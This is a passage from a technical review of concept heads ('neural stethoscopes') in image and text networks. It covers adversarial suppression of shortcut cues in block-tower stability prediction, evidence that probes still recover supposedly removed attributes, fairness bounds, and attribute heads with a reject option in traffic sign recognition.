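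The network trained only on hard towers answered "unstable" for 65% to 67% of the towers of every type, so its answers hardly depended on the picture. It failed even on the types it had trained on. It hadn't learned the cue backwards, which would have given nearly perfect accuracy on hard towers and nearly zero on easy ones. The architecture had enough capacity, since it got 94% of hard towers right after training on all four types, but training on hard towers alone didn't lead to a solution.

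### Reading a concept from different layers

The sign of λ sets the stethoscope's mode. When λ is zero, the stethoscope only reads the concept ("analytic" mode). A positive λ promotes the concept ("auxiliary" mode), and a negative λ suppresses it ("adversarial" mode).

Fuchs and colleagues began by reading. To compare layers fairly, they had to deal with the layers' different sizes. If every unit in a layer fed every unit in the stethoscope's first level, the stethoscope would have far more weights on a large layer than on a small one, and a higher accuracy there might only reflect the extra weights. They therefore first computed a shorter vector

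z′ = Mz + b

where most entries of the matrix M are permanently zero. The number of trainable entries is the same for every layer. Each unit in the layer has at least one connection, so the stethoscope can draw on all of them, and each entry of z′ has the same number of connections.

Suppose z′ has 100 entries and M has 10,000 trainable weights, so each entry of z′ combines 100 inputs. Each unit gets one connection on a layer with 10,000 units, and ten on average on a layer with 1,000 units. The stethoscope has the same number of weights in both cases.

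Fuchs and colleagues attached stethoscopes to many layers of a network trained to predict global stability, and trained the stethoscopes on three labels: global stability, local stability, and the interface at which a falling tower gives way. Local stability was easiest to read after a late block of layers called 7a and became harder to read from there to the output, while the other two labels kept getting easier to read. The researchers conjectured from this that local stability was a nuisance to the main task and that the point of failure was useful to it. They warned that other architectures might show quite different patterns.

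The curves don't show that the network used the local cue. Computing a tower's joint centre of mass requires the positions of the blocks, which also determine local stability, so local stability could be readable as a by-product. The network's pattern of errors after training on easy towers is better evidence that it used the cue.

### Promoting the point of failure

To test the conjecture, Fuchs and colleagues returned to the network that had failed when trained only on hard towers. They kept the same training towers and added a stethoscope that predicted the interface where the tower gives way. Accuracy on global stability rose from 51% to 90%. It was higher on hard towers than on easy ones, as expected, since the main task's training included no easy towers.

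Values of λ from 0.5 to 16 gave substantial gains. Much smaller values had too little effect on the encoder. Above this range, the concept loss dominated the main loss, and the main output's accuracy fell to chance. The useful range spans a factor of 32, so a coarse search would have found a good value in this case.

The concept helps because it is a more detailed version of the answer. If any interface gives way, the tower falls, so a layer from which the stethoscope can predict which interface fails contains the information the decoder needs. The label also rules out the misleading shortcut. In a type B tower no single block overhangs too far, so an encoder can't identify the failing interface from individual overhangs and has to represent how the weight above each interface is distributed. Labels for inner values similarly ruled out a wrong rule that fitted the training outputs in the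 toy example of Li and colleagues.

This is a very favourable case for a concept loss because the concept determines the main label and the simulator provides the concept's labels without error. Few concepts that people name in photographs are so closely tied to the main label.

### Promoting the misleading cue

In the next experiment, Fuchs and colleagues again used positive λ. They trained the main task on easy towers only, and gave the stethoscope local stability labels for towers of all four types. As λ increased, the stethoscope became more accurate, but the main output improved only slightly on easy towers and got worse on hard ones.

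A small calculation shows how this can happen even though the concept loss never changes the decoder's weights. Suppose the layer has two units. The first is +2 if the tower is locally unstable and −2 if it is locally stable. The second is +1 if the tower is globally unstable and −1 if it is globally stable. The decoder is a single neuron that starts with zero weights and outputs "unstable" when its score is positive.

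Every easy training tower has activations (2, 1) or (−2, −1). The average first update with a step size of 1 changes the decoder's weights to (1, 0.5). Later updates keep the weights in the same proportion because every training example lies on the same line. A type C tower, which is locally unstable but stands, has activations (2, −1). Its score is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the decoder wrongly classifies it as unstable.

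If the first unit's values shrink to +0.5 and −0.5, the first update gives weights (0.25, 0.5). The type C tower has activations (0.5, −1), so its score is 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375, which gives the right answer. In both cases the layer contains everything needed to classify every tower, and the decoder gets every easy tower right. But when two signals agree in training, gradient descent gives more weight to the larger one, and a positive λ on local stability makes the misleading signal larger.

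Enlarging the point-of-failure signal carries no such risk, because it is consistent with the right answer on every tower. The concept loss works the same way in both experiments, but its effect on the main output depends on whether the relation between concept and answer still holds outside the training data. The loss can't measure this, so whoever chooses the sign of λ has to know it beforehand.

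### Suppressing the misleading cue

With a negative λ, the stethoscope still learns to predict local stability, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. This is adversarial training, which others have also used to reduce the effect of unwanted differences between hospitals in medical images.

Reversing the sign of the concept loss works badly when the stethoscope is accurate. For a one-neuron head, the gradient at the activations is λ(p − c)w. If a tower has the concept and the head assigns the concept a probability of 0.99, then p − c is only −0.01, so the encoder receives almost no gradient when the concept is most readable.

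Fuchs and colleagues therefore replaced the encoder's loss with

L_main + |λ| · L_flipped

where L_flipped is the stethoscope's loss with the concept labels reversed. The gradient at the activations of a one-neuron head becomes |λ|(p − (1 − c))w. In the example, its size rises from 0.01 to 0.99 times |λ| times the length of w, and its direction stays the same. The push fades only when the head is confidently wrong.

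In the main experiment, Fuchs and colleagues again trained the network on the main task with easy towers, and trained the stethoscope on local stability with all four types of tower. Accuracy rose from 66% to 88% on hard towers and remained high on easy ones. The network's predictions also became less correlated with local stability. The researchers showed several hard towers that the network classified correctly only after this training, at λ = −8.

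"Neural Stethoscopes" also tests the idea on images of handwritten digits, adding a hint that named the digit during training but was random in testing. In one version, the hint passed through a separate encoder that only multiplied it by a single adjustable number. Without suppression, a network trained with perfect hints ignored the image and copied the hint. A negative λ pushed this multiplier towards zero, and the network learned to read the digits. The more reliable the hints were in training, the larger |λ| had to be.

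In the other version, the hint was a pattern of bright pixels in the image, so the hint and the digit passed through the same encoder. Suppressing the hint worked less well, and a large |λ| severely damaged digit recognition, because an encoder can also stop the stethoscope from predicting the hint by discarding everything about the image. Concepts in photographs are more like this version, since they seldom come as a separate input.

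### Why accuracy below chance is a warning

On the towers, suppression stopped working near |λ| = 10. Beyond that value, the main output got worse and its correlation with local stability rose again, although the stethoscope's accuracy had fallen below 50%.

An accuracy well below 50% shows that the encoder has not removed the information about local stability. Half the towers are locally stable, so if the activations contained no such information, any guess based on them would be right about half the time. If a stethoscope is right on only 40% of a large set of towers, reversing its answers would make it right on 60%. To make it wrong this often, the encoder has to detect local stability and represent it in a form that the stethoscope misclassifies.

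The flipped-label loss encourages this because it is lowest when the stethoscope is confidently wrong about every tower. At moderate |λ|, the main loss and the stethoscope's own learning keep the encoder from reaching that minimum. At large |λ|, the encoder again represents the cue strongly, and the decoder can use it.

A head can stay below chance only because the encoder keeps changing. On a fixed encoder, further training would correct the head's reversed answers. Fuchs and colleagues ran nearly this test when they froze the main network after 120 epochs of adversarial training (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and kept training the stethoscope. Its accuracy on local stability recovered to the level it had reached on a network with no suppression.

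The layer had therefore contained the information throughout. They concluded that the encoder had obscured it by constantly changing how it represented local stability, which also made the information harder for the decoder to use. The rise to 88% is therefore evidence that the main output depended less on the cue, but not that the layer had lost the information.

### The extra labels for hard towers

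The stethoscope in these experiments had labels for hard towers, while the main task had labels only for easy ones. The encoder therefore trained on pictures of hard towers, though without their global stability labels. This wider range of pictures might explain the improvement.

The experiment with positive λ is a good control for this, because it used the same pictures and labels, yet accuracy on hard towers fell. More varied pictures alone were therefore not enough, and the sign of λ mattered.

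But the method couldn't have worked without the hard towers. For easy towers, the local and global labels are identical, so a negative λ would train the encoder to make the same label easy for the decoder to predict and hard for the stethoscope to predict. Suppressing a shortcut requires some examples where the shortcut and the answer disagree, with concept labels for those examples.

Fuchs and colleagues describe their set-up as a hypothetical case in which local labels are easier to get than global ones. Ordinary training is better if global labels for hard towers are available. The network trained on all four types got 94% of hard towers right without a stethoscope, compared with 88% with suppression. The adversarial stethoscope is useful mainly when someone can label the cue on the counterexamples but can't label the answer.

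### Evidence from text

The recovery of the frozen network's stethoscope was an early example of a result others have since found many times. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They tried to remove the author's race, gender or age from the encoder's activations for each tweet, using a head with one hidden layer and a reversed gradient. During training, the head's accuracy fell to about 50%, chance level for their balanced data. They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture on the same tweets.

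| Main task | Hidden attribute | New probe, ordinary training | New probe, adversarial training | Main accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training made the attributes harder to read from the layer, but only slightly for gender and age. For race in the sentiment task, the head used in training had an accuracy of 49.0% when a new probe reached 56.0%. A probe reached 59.7% on tweets that were not used in the adversarial training. The accuracy of the head used in training is therefore a poor guide to what the layer contains.

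Stronger suppression helped only up to a point. Elazar and Goldberg tried heads with up to 8,000 hidden units, values of |λ| up to 5, and several heads at once. Five heads lowered the probe's accuracy for race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but the main task stayed at chance with ten heads, and also with one head at |λ| = 5. No setting worked best across all the tasks, and none removed an attribute completely.

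They ruled out the explanation that the encoder had only memorized how to hide the attributes of its training tweets, because new probes also succeeded on those tweets. Rare words may partly explain the probes' success. Tweets that the probes consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes disagreed, and the encoder has few chances to change how it represents a word it seldom sees.

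### Evidence from medical images

Recent work on images also suggests that a network can retain information that training was meant to remove. In *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026), probes could still tell which of two collections a skin image came from after training with a reversed gradient. Their area under the curve, which is the probability that a probe scores a random image from one collection above a random image from the other, was between 0.72 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) likewise reports that the training head's predictions became less accurate while a separate logistic regression still recovered much of the information.

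The closest parallel to the block towers is in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026). Müller and Berens chose training images in which an irrelevant property agreed with the diagnosis 95% of the time, then tested on images in which this relation was reversed. In chest X-rays, the diagnosis was fluid around the lungs and the property was the patient's sex. In eye scans, the diagnosis was deposits under the retina and the property was an artificial filter that imitated scanner noise.

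The table shows the area under the curve for the diagnosis on the reversed test images, as a percentage. It also shows how accurately a probe could read the irrelevant property from the layer, where 50% is chance. Rebalancing means showing the network the rare combinations of diagnosis and property more often.

| Training method | X-rays: diagnosis | X-rays: property | Eye scans: diagnosis | Eye scans: property |
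|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46 | 85% | 74 | 84% |
| Adversarial | 64 | 69% | 93 | 76% |
| Rebalancing | 84 | 67% | 90 | 80% |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 85 | 54% | 98 | 55% |

Adversarial training helped in both cases but did not remove the property in either. On the eye scans, performance rose from 74 to 93, although the probe could still identify the filter in 76% of images. The tower experiments also showed that suppression can make the main output more reliable while leaving the concept in the layer.

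Rebalancing did much better than adversarial training on the X-rays, but the two were close on the eye scans, given how much the results varied between runs. Müller and Berens could rebalance because 5% of their training images broke the pattern and had a diagnosis label. Fuchs and colleagues had no such images for the main task, so they couldn't have rebalanced.

The method in the last row of the table replaces the adversarial head with distance correlation, a statistic that is zero only when two sets of numbers are independent. Müller and Berens divided the layer into one part for the diagnosis and another for the property, and penalized the distance correlation between them. The method worked poorly on the X-rays without rebalancing, scoring 49, but with rebalancing it matched or beat every other method on both sets of medical images and left little information about the property in the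 diagnosis part.

### The kind of probe matters

A failed probe is also only weak evidence that a concept is gone, since a more flexible one may succeed. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a small network that compresses 16 features into four units and reconstructs them. They trained it to stop outputting one feature by penalizing that output instead of using an adversarial head. When the encoder could change at the same rate as the decoder, a linear probe's area under the curve for the feature fell from 0.867 to 0.511, but more flexible predictors still detected traces of it.

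They also found that training only the other outputs could weaken the feature. A concept's representation in a layer can therefore weaken because it interferes with computing the other outputs. Features have to share directions in a network this small, so the effect may be weaker in a wide layer.

### Why suppression can fail even in theory

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that imperfect training is not the only cause of the problem. They prove that, under certain conditions, the adversarial head can be equally accurate on two versions of a layer when only one still depends on the concept, and that the main loss can favour the version that depends on it.

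Suppose each input has a task feature m, whose sign is the correct answer, and a concept feature g, whose sign is the concept label. The four inputs (m, g) are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1). The layer has one unit, and both the decoder and the concept head can use only the sign of its output.

If the unit computes m, its values are 1, −1, 3 and −3. The decoder is always right, and the concept head is right half the time. If the unit computes m + 0.5g, its values are 1.5, −1.5, 2.5 and −2.5. No sign has changed, so both accuracies stay the same. But the smallest distance from zero grows from 1 to 1.5, or to 1.34 after rescaling for the size of the weights. Training usually increases this margin because a larger margin makes the answers more confident. It can therefore produce the layer that mixes in the concept, even though the head's accuracy remains at chance.

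The proof assumes a fixed encoder followed by linear layers, so they also tested ordinary language networks. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words such as "never" as the unwanted concept. They measured how much the main output depended on the concept with a spuriousness score:

|1 − (accuracy on counterexamples) / (accuracy of a clean classifier on counterexamples)|

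Counterexamples are inputs on which the concept points to the wrong answer. A clean classifier is one trained so that it can't benefit from the concept. A score of zero means the concept does no harm.

Adversarial training lowered the score on the contradiction task but left it well above zero. On two sets of tweets, it made no significant difference. When Kumar and colleagues started from a clean classifier, adversarial training raised the score, so it made the network use a concept it had previously ignored.

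The tower results look better by this measure. Hard towers are the counterexamples, and the network trained on all four types can serve as a clean classifier, because local stability did not predict the answer in its training data. With that network's 94% as the reference, the score falls from 0.30 without the stethoscope to 0.06 with it. One likely reason is that the stethoscope was trained on equal numbers of all four types, so the concept and the answer were unrelated in its training data. Kumar and colleagues studied the harder case in which the two are correlated.

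They also object to treating a successful probe as proof that suppression failed, since a layer can contain information that the main output doesn't use. And if the concept agrees with the answer on 80% of inputs, a probe can predict the concept with 80% accuracy from the answer alone. In their contradiction experiment, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at about this level of agreement, so the probe may have been using only the answer.

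### When removal would damage the main task

Even a perfect method has a cost if the concept and the answer really are related. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, use a known bound to show this. Suppose a layer contains no information about whether an input belongs to group 0 or group 1. Let e₀ and e₁ be the main output's error rates in the two groups, and π₀ and π₁ the shares of each group for which the true answer is "yes". Then

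e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

For the towers, the two groups are locally stable and locally unstable towers, and "yes" means that the tower falls. Among easy towers, no locally stable tower falls and every locally unstable one does, so the two error rates must add up to at least 1. That is no better than guessing, which confirms that suppression can't work with easy towers alone. Among all four types, half of each group falls, so the lower bound on the sum is zero and removing the cue needn't reduce accuracy.

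Most real data lie in between. Parikh and colleagues tried to remove demographic attributes from networks trained on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. No method removed an attribute completely. On one Dutch dataset, which they had altered so that the groups' true rates differed more, their most effective method cut a probe's area under the curve from 0.77 to 0.52, but the main task's area under the curve also fell, from 0.90 to 0.71.

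A less demanding goal is to hide the attribute only among inputs with the same true answer. On the Dutch data, this kept the main-task score at 0.89, although a probe could still predict the attribute across the whole dataset with an area under the curve of 0.68. It wouldn't have helped with easy towers alone, because each answer there occurs with only one value of the cue, so the condition is already met.

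Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found adversarial training beneficial because it failed to remove the attribute. Weak suppression would discourage a network from relying on the attribute more than it needs to, without destroying information that the task requires. The block tower results are at least compatible with this, since the best results came at moderate |λ| and the layer still contained the cue afterwards.

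### Removal with a guarantee

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) called the complete removal of a concept from a layer, so that even a nonlinear probe can't find it, a largely open problem. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, have since given conditions that are sufficient for it. They take the activations x of a finished language model and train a new encoder to turn them into a vector z. A new decoder then has to reconstruct x from z and the concept label c together. The loss is

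(reconstruction error) + λ · (dependence between z and c)

The second term is a statistic that, like distance correlation, has a population value of zero only if z and c are independent. The encoder is therefore not trained against an adversarial head. Since the decoder receives the concept label separately, z doesn't need to contain it. If the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of c, no probe can read the concept from z, and z keeps all the other information in x.

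The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else that determines x. Local stability is independent of the answer when all four tower types are equally common, but concepts in collected data often lack this independence. The guarantee also describes the ideal result, which Simai and colleagues note that training on a finite sample may not reach, so they tested their results with nonlinear probes on held-out data.

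## Concept heads in traffic sign recognition

Traffic signs are a convenient step from simulated towers to photographs. Regulations fix the colour, shape and symbol of every sign, so a lookup table can convert a photograph's class label into concept labels. For example, "speed limit 30" becomes round, red and white, 3, and 0. Two studies have relied on this with the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of photographs of 43 classes of sign, but only one trained the concept heads together with the network.

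### Reading digits from a finished classifier

Schwalbe and Schels proposed training concept heads jointly with the network as part of a safety argument for cars. In their experiment, however, they fitted the heads to the activations of an already trained classifier, so these heads are probes. The experiment can show that digits are readable from an ordinary sign classifier's activations, but not whether a concept loss would make them more readable. Schwalbe accordingly listed it among the post-hoc methods in her later review.

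The classifier distinguished 15 of the 43 classes with 98.2% accuracy. It had four convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and took 48-by-48-pixel images. The concepts were the digits on the five speed limit signs among the 15 classes. For each digit, Schwalbe and Schels collected every image that contained it and added three randomly chosen other images for every seven of these. They could give the digit a fixed position instead of marking it in each photograph, because signs of the same class look very similar.

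Each head takes its input from the third convolutional layer through a window 3 positions wide and 4 high. An earlier method used single positions, which proved too narrow here. The window has to cover the whole digit, or at least a part that identifies it. A 3 and a 5 have the same lower half, so that half alone isn't enough to distinguish them. The head is a convolution, and at each position it estimates the probability that the window is centred on the digit. Its weights are the concept embedding, with one entry per channel for each of the 12 positions in the window.

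Such a head needs a score that takes into account where it finds the digit. Schwalbe and Schels used the set intersection over union, which compares the predicted region M with the true region T over the whole test set:

score = (Σ T·M + 1) / (Σ (T + M − T·M) + 1)

T is 1 at pixels that belong to the digit and 0 elsewhere, M is the prediction for the same pixel, and both sums run over all pixels of all test images. The numerator counts pixels that lie in both regions, and the denominator counts pixels that lie in either. Adding 1 to each avoids a division by zero. If the digit covers 1,000 pixels in total and the head marks 1,000, 640 of them correctly, the union has 1,360 pixels and the score is 641/1,361, or 0.47. Marks on an image without the digit lower the score because they enlarge only the union.

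### Which loss finds the digit

The best heads for the digit 3 scored about 0.47. The table shows the mean of ten runs for the main losses. "Pretrained" refers to the head's weights, not the classifier's. In the pretrained runs, Schwalbe and Schels first trained the head on a balanced set of windows with and without the digit, where its accuracy averaged 91%, and then on whole images.

| Loss for the head | Pretrained head | Head not pretrained |
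|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.473 | 0.094 |
| Squared error | 0.423 | 0.025 |
| Overlap of digit and of background | 0.313 | 0.016 |
| The same, with the rarer pixels weighted up | 0.308 | 0.138 |
| Direct overlap (the negative of the score) | 0.264 | 0.325 |

Cross-entropy gave the best result with pretraining and nearly failed without it. Schwalbe and Schels suspect that cross-entropy and squared error don't account enough for how far a prediction is from the digit's centre. The digit's rarity probably matters too. If 1 position in 100 is positive, a head that outputs 1% everywhere has an average cross-entropy of only 0.056, even though it hasn't located the digit. Their other results fit this explanation, since giving only the rarer pixels more weight raised the score in each of four otherwise identical comparisons without pretraining.

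The direct overlap loss avoids the problem because correctly predicted background adds nothing to either sum in the formula, so a head that outputs "no" everywhere scores close to zero. This loss worked without any pretraining, but its scores depend heavily on how one turns the head's output into a region. The loss led the head to mark only pixels well inside the digit, so Schwalbe and Schels enlarged the predicted regions before scoring. Without the enlargement, the scores were 0.047 with pretraining and 0.093 without pretraining.

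For every loss that converged, more than half of a head's weights could also be set to zero without lowering the score, and sometimes this raised it. A digit's direction in the layer therefore needs fewer than half of the activations in the window.

When location heads are trained jointly with the encoder, a head that learns to predict "no" everywhere sends the encoder almost no useful gradient, so it makes sense to pretrain the head or use an overlap-based loss. In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) later replaced the direct overlap loss with the related Dice loss, which they describe as more stable, and added balanced cross-entropy, weighted 5 to 1 in favor of Dice. They fitted heads for eyes, noses and mouths to three already trained networks and obtained scores above 0.22 in every case, including 0.35 for eyes in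 one network. Repeated runs gave different directions for the same concept, so they averaged the directions from 15 runs.

### Training attributes and class together

Kronenberger and Haselhoff (2020), in *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models*, trained concept heads jointly with a sign classifier on all 43 classes. The concepts, which they call attributes, are the main and border colours, four shapes, the digits 0 to 9, and 13 symbols such as a truck, a bicycle or a traffic light.

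They start from the joint probability p(y, z | x) of the class y and the list of attributes z, given the image x. The training loss is −log p(y, z | x), averaged over the training images. There are several ways to write this probability as a product, and each corresponds to a different wiring of the network:

independent heads: p(y | x) · p(z | x)

attributes that use the class: p(y | x) · p(z | y, x)

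class that uses the attributes: p(z | x) · p(y | z, x)

The second and third lines follow from the definition of conditional probability. The first is an assumption that the class and the attributes are independent given the image. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. If the attributes are also independent of one another, the loss becomes the main loss plus one cross-entropy per attribute, each with a loss weight of 1. This is single concept enforcement as defined earlier.

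In the second wiring, the attribute heads also receive the predicted class as input. That prediction is mostly wrong early in training, so Kronenberger and Haselhoff supplied the true class for the first iterations. In the third wiring, the classifier receives the predicted attributes as well as its usual features, so the network isn't a concept bottleneck model. Kronenberger and Haselhoff also built a version of each of these two wirings in which the attributes can depend on one another, as shape and colour do on real signs.

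The network is a reduced version of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. The colour heads take input from the second convolutional layer, the shape heads from the third, and the digit and symbol heads from the fourth, on the reasoning that deeper layers represent more complicated things. Each concept loss can change only the layers up to the one its head is attached to, so an error in the colour affects the first two layers and an error in a digit affects all four.

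The table gives the results. The third and fourth columns are for the reject option described below, and the last column can be derived from the other three.

| Model | Class accuracy | Predictions rejected | Accuracy on the rest | Share of errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attributes | 92.20% | – | – | – |
| Independent heads | 92.34% | 15.05% | 98.14% | 79% |
| Attributes use the class | 90.75% | 12.64% | 95.33% | 56% |
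| Attributes use the class and one another | 92.03% | 10.15% | 95.29% | 47% |
| Class uses the attributes | 98.04% | 11.72% | 99.35% | 71% |
| Class uses the attributes, which use one another | 97.86% | 10.22% | 99.27% | 69% |

Independent heads barely changed accuracy on the main task, which was 92.34% with them and 92.20% without. This result is useful for anyone who worries that enforcing concepts reduces accuracy. But it doesn't show that enforcement worked, because Kronenberger and Haselhoff don't compare new probes on networks trained with and without the attributes. The attributes may be just as readable without the concept losses.

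Accuracy was lowest, at 90.75%, in one of the two models whose attribute heads use the predicted class. Kronenberger and Haselhoff point out that this may be because the attribute losses in such models flow back through the class output and change the classifier's weights, which they can't do when the heads are independent.

### Why feeding attributes to the classifier helped

The jump to 98.04% is large, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the attributes. The reference network has 0.29 million parameters, while the networks with attributes have between 4.6 and 4.8 million. The network with independent heads is as big as the others and didn't improve, but its extra parameters are in branches that don't feed into the classifier. When the class prediction uses the attributes, those branches do feed into it. Kronenberger and Haselhoff credit both the additional knowledge and the additional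 parameters. A fair comparison would keep the same connections and remove the attribute losses.

The wiring also gives the classifier a shortcut to the early layers, because the colour and shape heads take their input from the second and third layers. The classifier could benefit from this shortcut even if the heads predicted nothing a person would recognize. The reference network was also probably weak. On the same benchmark, two small convolutional networks in *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) reached F1 scores of 0.968 and 0.985. The F1 score combines missed signs and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The comparison is loose because Kronenberger and Haselhoff added artificial signs to their data, but the attributes may mostly have raised a weak network to ordinary performance.

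A comparison using photographs of cars comes closer to controlling for network size. Manole and Dioşan (2026), in *An Analysis of Multi-Task Architectures for the Hierarchic Multi-Label Problem*, trained networks to predict a car's model, such as Logan, and its make, such as Dacia. The two heads are parallel in one version, while in the other the model head also receives the make scores. With one of the base networks, the two versions have 7.20 and 7.21 million parameters, so a difference between them can't be due to size. Predicting the make as well improved their convolutional network in almost all settings, on both collections of photographs. They also mention that uncertainty weighting brought no benefit.

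New sign classifiers still use shape and colour. In *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*, Mishra and Lone (2025) combine learned shape and colour features with those of CLIP, a large network trained on images and their captions. Based on their ablations, they attribute the gains to the knowledge in CLIP rather than to the more complex architecture. They found that classifiers trained only on daytime signs reached a class-averaged precision of 54% to 71% at night, compared with more than 90% when the training data included night scenes. A concept head trained on daytime photographs could easily fail in the same way.

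### Rejecting predictions that the attributes don't support

Kronenberger and Haselhoff also use the attributes to check the predicted class. They are concerned that a classifier will still output the most likely class when a sign has graffiti or dirt on it. For each class, they list which attributes are necessary and which are sufficient. A bicycle symbol, for example, is sufficient for "bicycle lane". The predicted attributes then determine a set of possible classes, and the system accepts the predicted class only if it is the only one in this set.

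They give three examples. In the first, the network predicts "speed limit 80" and the heads find a round red and white sign with an 8 and a 0, so the system accepts the prediction. In the second, the network makes the same prediction but no head finds the 8. This leaves no possible class, so the system rejects the prediction. In the third, the network predicts "bicycle lane" and the heads find both a bicycle and the symbol for an uneven road. This leaves two possible classes, so the system rejects the prediction.

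With independent heads, accuracy rose from 92.34% on all signs to 98.14% on accepted signs. Out of 10,000 signs, this network misclassifies 766. The rule rejects 1,505, of which 608 are misclassified and 897 are correct. It therefore removes most of the errors, but also rejects about three correct predictions for every two wrong ones. When the class prediction uses the attributes, the network makes fewer errors, and a larger share of the rejected predictions are correct. Of 1,172 rejected signs, 139 are misclassified and 1,033 are correct.

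The last column of the table shows that the check rejected 79% of the errors when the heads were independent, but only 56% or 47% when they received the predicted class. Kronenberger and Haselhoff don't discuss this difference, but it is expected. If the classifier mistakes an 80 for a 30 and passes "30" to the attribute heads, they are more likely to predict a 3, which agrees with the wrong class, so the check misses the error. Concept heads that are supposed to check the main output therefore shouldn't receive it as an input.

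The reported attribute accuracy ranges from 84.95% to 89.85% and is highest for a model whose attributes use the class. In all five models, this accuracy and the rejection rate add up to exactly 100%, so both probably come from measuring how often the attributes single out the predicted class. If so, the accuracy measures agreement with the classifier, and we don't know how often each head was right about the picture.

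Kronenberger and Haselhoff also do not compare their rule with the obvious alternative of rejecting the predictions with the lowest class probability. That alternative needs no concept labels and might remove as many errors. But the attributes supply a reason for rejecting a prediction, such as a missing 8, that an engineer can investigate.

### When a head learns the class instead of the concept

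When concept labels come from a lookup table, a head can match them without detecting the concept. On real German signs, the only square sign with a yellow centre is "priority road". A head trained to find yellow centres can get every real photograph right by detecting squares, or anything else typical of that class. Its loss is then the same as that of a second classifier for "priority road". Training it jointly strengthens the class signal in the layer but does not specifically help the layer represent colour.

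Suppose a layer has one unit for an octagonal outline, which is +1 when the outline is present and −1 when it is absent, and one for the word STOP, which is likewise +2 or −2. Real signs have both features or neither. If half the training images are stop signs and an "octagon" head starts with zero weights, its first update (with a step size of 1) gives it the weights (0.5, 1), so it relies mainly on the word. An artificial diamond-shaped sign that reads STOP can reveal this error. Its activations are (−1, 2), so the head's score is 1.5, and the head assigns an 82% probability that the diamond is an octagon.

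If the training images are artificial and all four combinations of outline and word are equally common, the word no longer predicts the outline. The first update then gives (0.5, 0), and the same diamond gets a probability of 38%. If only 39% of the images are artificial and the rest are real, the first update gives (0.5, 0.61), and the diamond still gets 67%. But signs like this one keep producing large errors, and later updates reduce the weight on the word until the head classifies them correctly.

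Artificial signs made up about 39% of Kronenberger and Haselhoff's data. These signs recombined colours, shapes and symbols from the benchmark, and included square signs with main colours other than yellow. Dankworth and colleagues created a separate set of 7,227 artificial signs for fitting concept heads to trained networks. Each sign combines a shape, a colour scheme and a symbol on a random background, with all shapes and all colours equally common. The set includes a blue diamond-shaped stop sign and a yellow triangular 100 km/h sign. They explain that they needed such signs because the concepts "octagon" and "STOP" can't be distinguished using real signs.

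A network can often tell artificial signs from photographs of real ones, so it could learn the concept on the artificial signs and still use the class on the real ones. Dankworth and colleagues mixed some real images into their concept data to reduce the difference between the two. A direct test would need real photographs in which the concept and the class disagree, but there are very few because signs are standardized.

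Another experiment in the same paper shows how readily sign classifiers take such shortcuts. Dankworth and colleagues pasted a rectangle of 5 by 5 pixels onto every training image, in a colour unique to the class, and then tested the networks on the original images. For four of the five architectures, F1 scores fell from between 0.83 and 0.97 with ordinary training to between 0.13 and 0.69. The fifth was unaffected. A concept head could use the rectangle as well as a classifier could, because on real signs the class determines every concept.

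Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the test images have the same correlations as the training images. Stronger correlations can even raise it. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) varied how often colour and digit agreed in a set of coloured handwritten digits. The more often they agreed, the more accurately the networks predicted the concepts, since they could infer the digit from the colour. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) proves that a concept predictor can reach a low error using only other concepts, if enough of them correlate with the one it should predict. Heads added to finished networks have the same problem. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

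The digit experiment of Schwalbe and Schels has this weakness too. In the benchmark, a 3 appears only on the 30 km/h sign, so "contains the digit 3" and "speed limit 30" are the same label. The head has to find the right place in the image, which makes it harder to ignore the digit altogether. But Schwalbe and Schels had no 130 km/h signs to test it on, so we can't tell whether the head would find the 3 there.

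### Where to attach the heads

Kronenberger and Haselhoff chose the layers for their heads by reasoning and didn't test alternatives. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding*, followed a similar order in UPerNet, a network that labels scenes, objects, parts, materials and textures in everyday photographs. The scene head reads the deepest feature map, while the object and part heads read a combination of maps from all depths, which worked better for objects than the finest map alone. The material head reads the finest map, which also contains information from deeper layers, so recognizing a region as a cup can help the head classify it as paper or plastic. The texture head reads an early layer of the encoder. Xiao and colleagues blocked its gradient and trained it last because its training images were close-ups that harmed the other tasks. This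 makes it a probe in the terms used here, and it picked the right texture from 47 options 35% of the time. The other heads did change the network, with small gains and losses. Adding parts, scenes and materials to the training lowered the overlap score for objects from 24.7% to 23.4%, while materials rose from 52.8% to 54.2% compared with training on materials alone. Rabold and colleagues also found no single best layer, as the best one for eyes, noses and mouths could differ within the same network.

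### Joint training in recent driving networks

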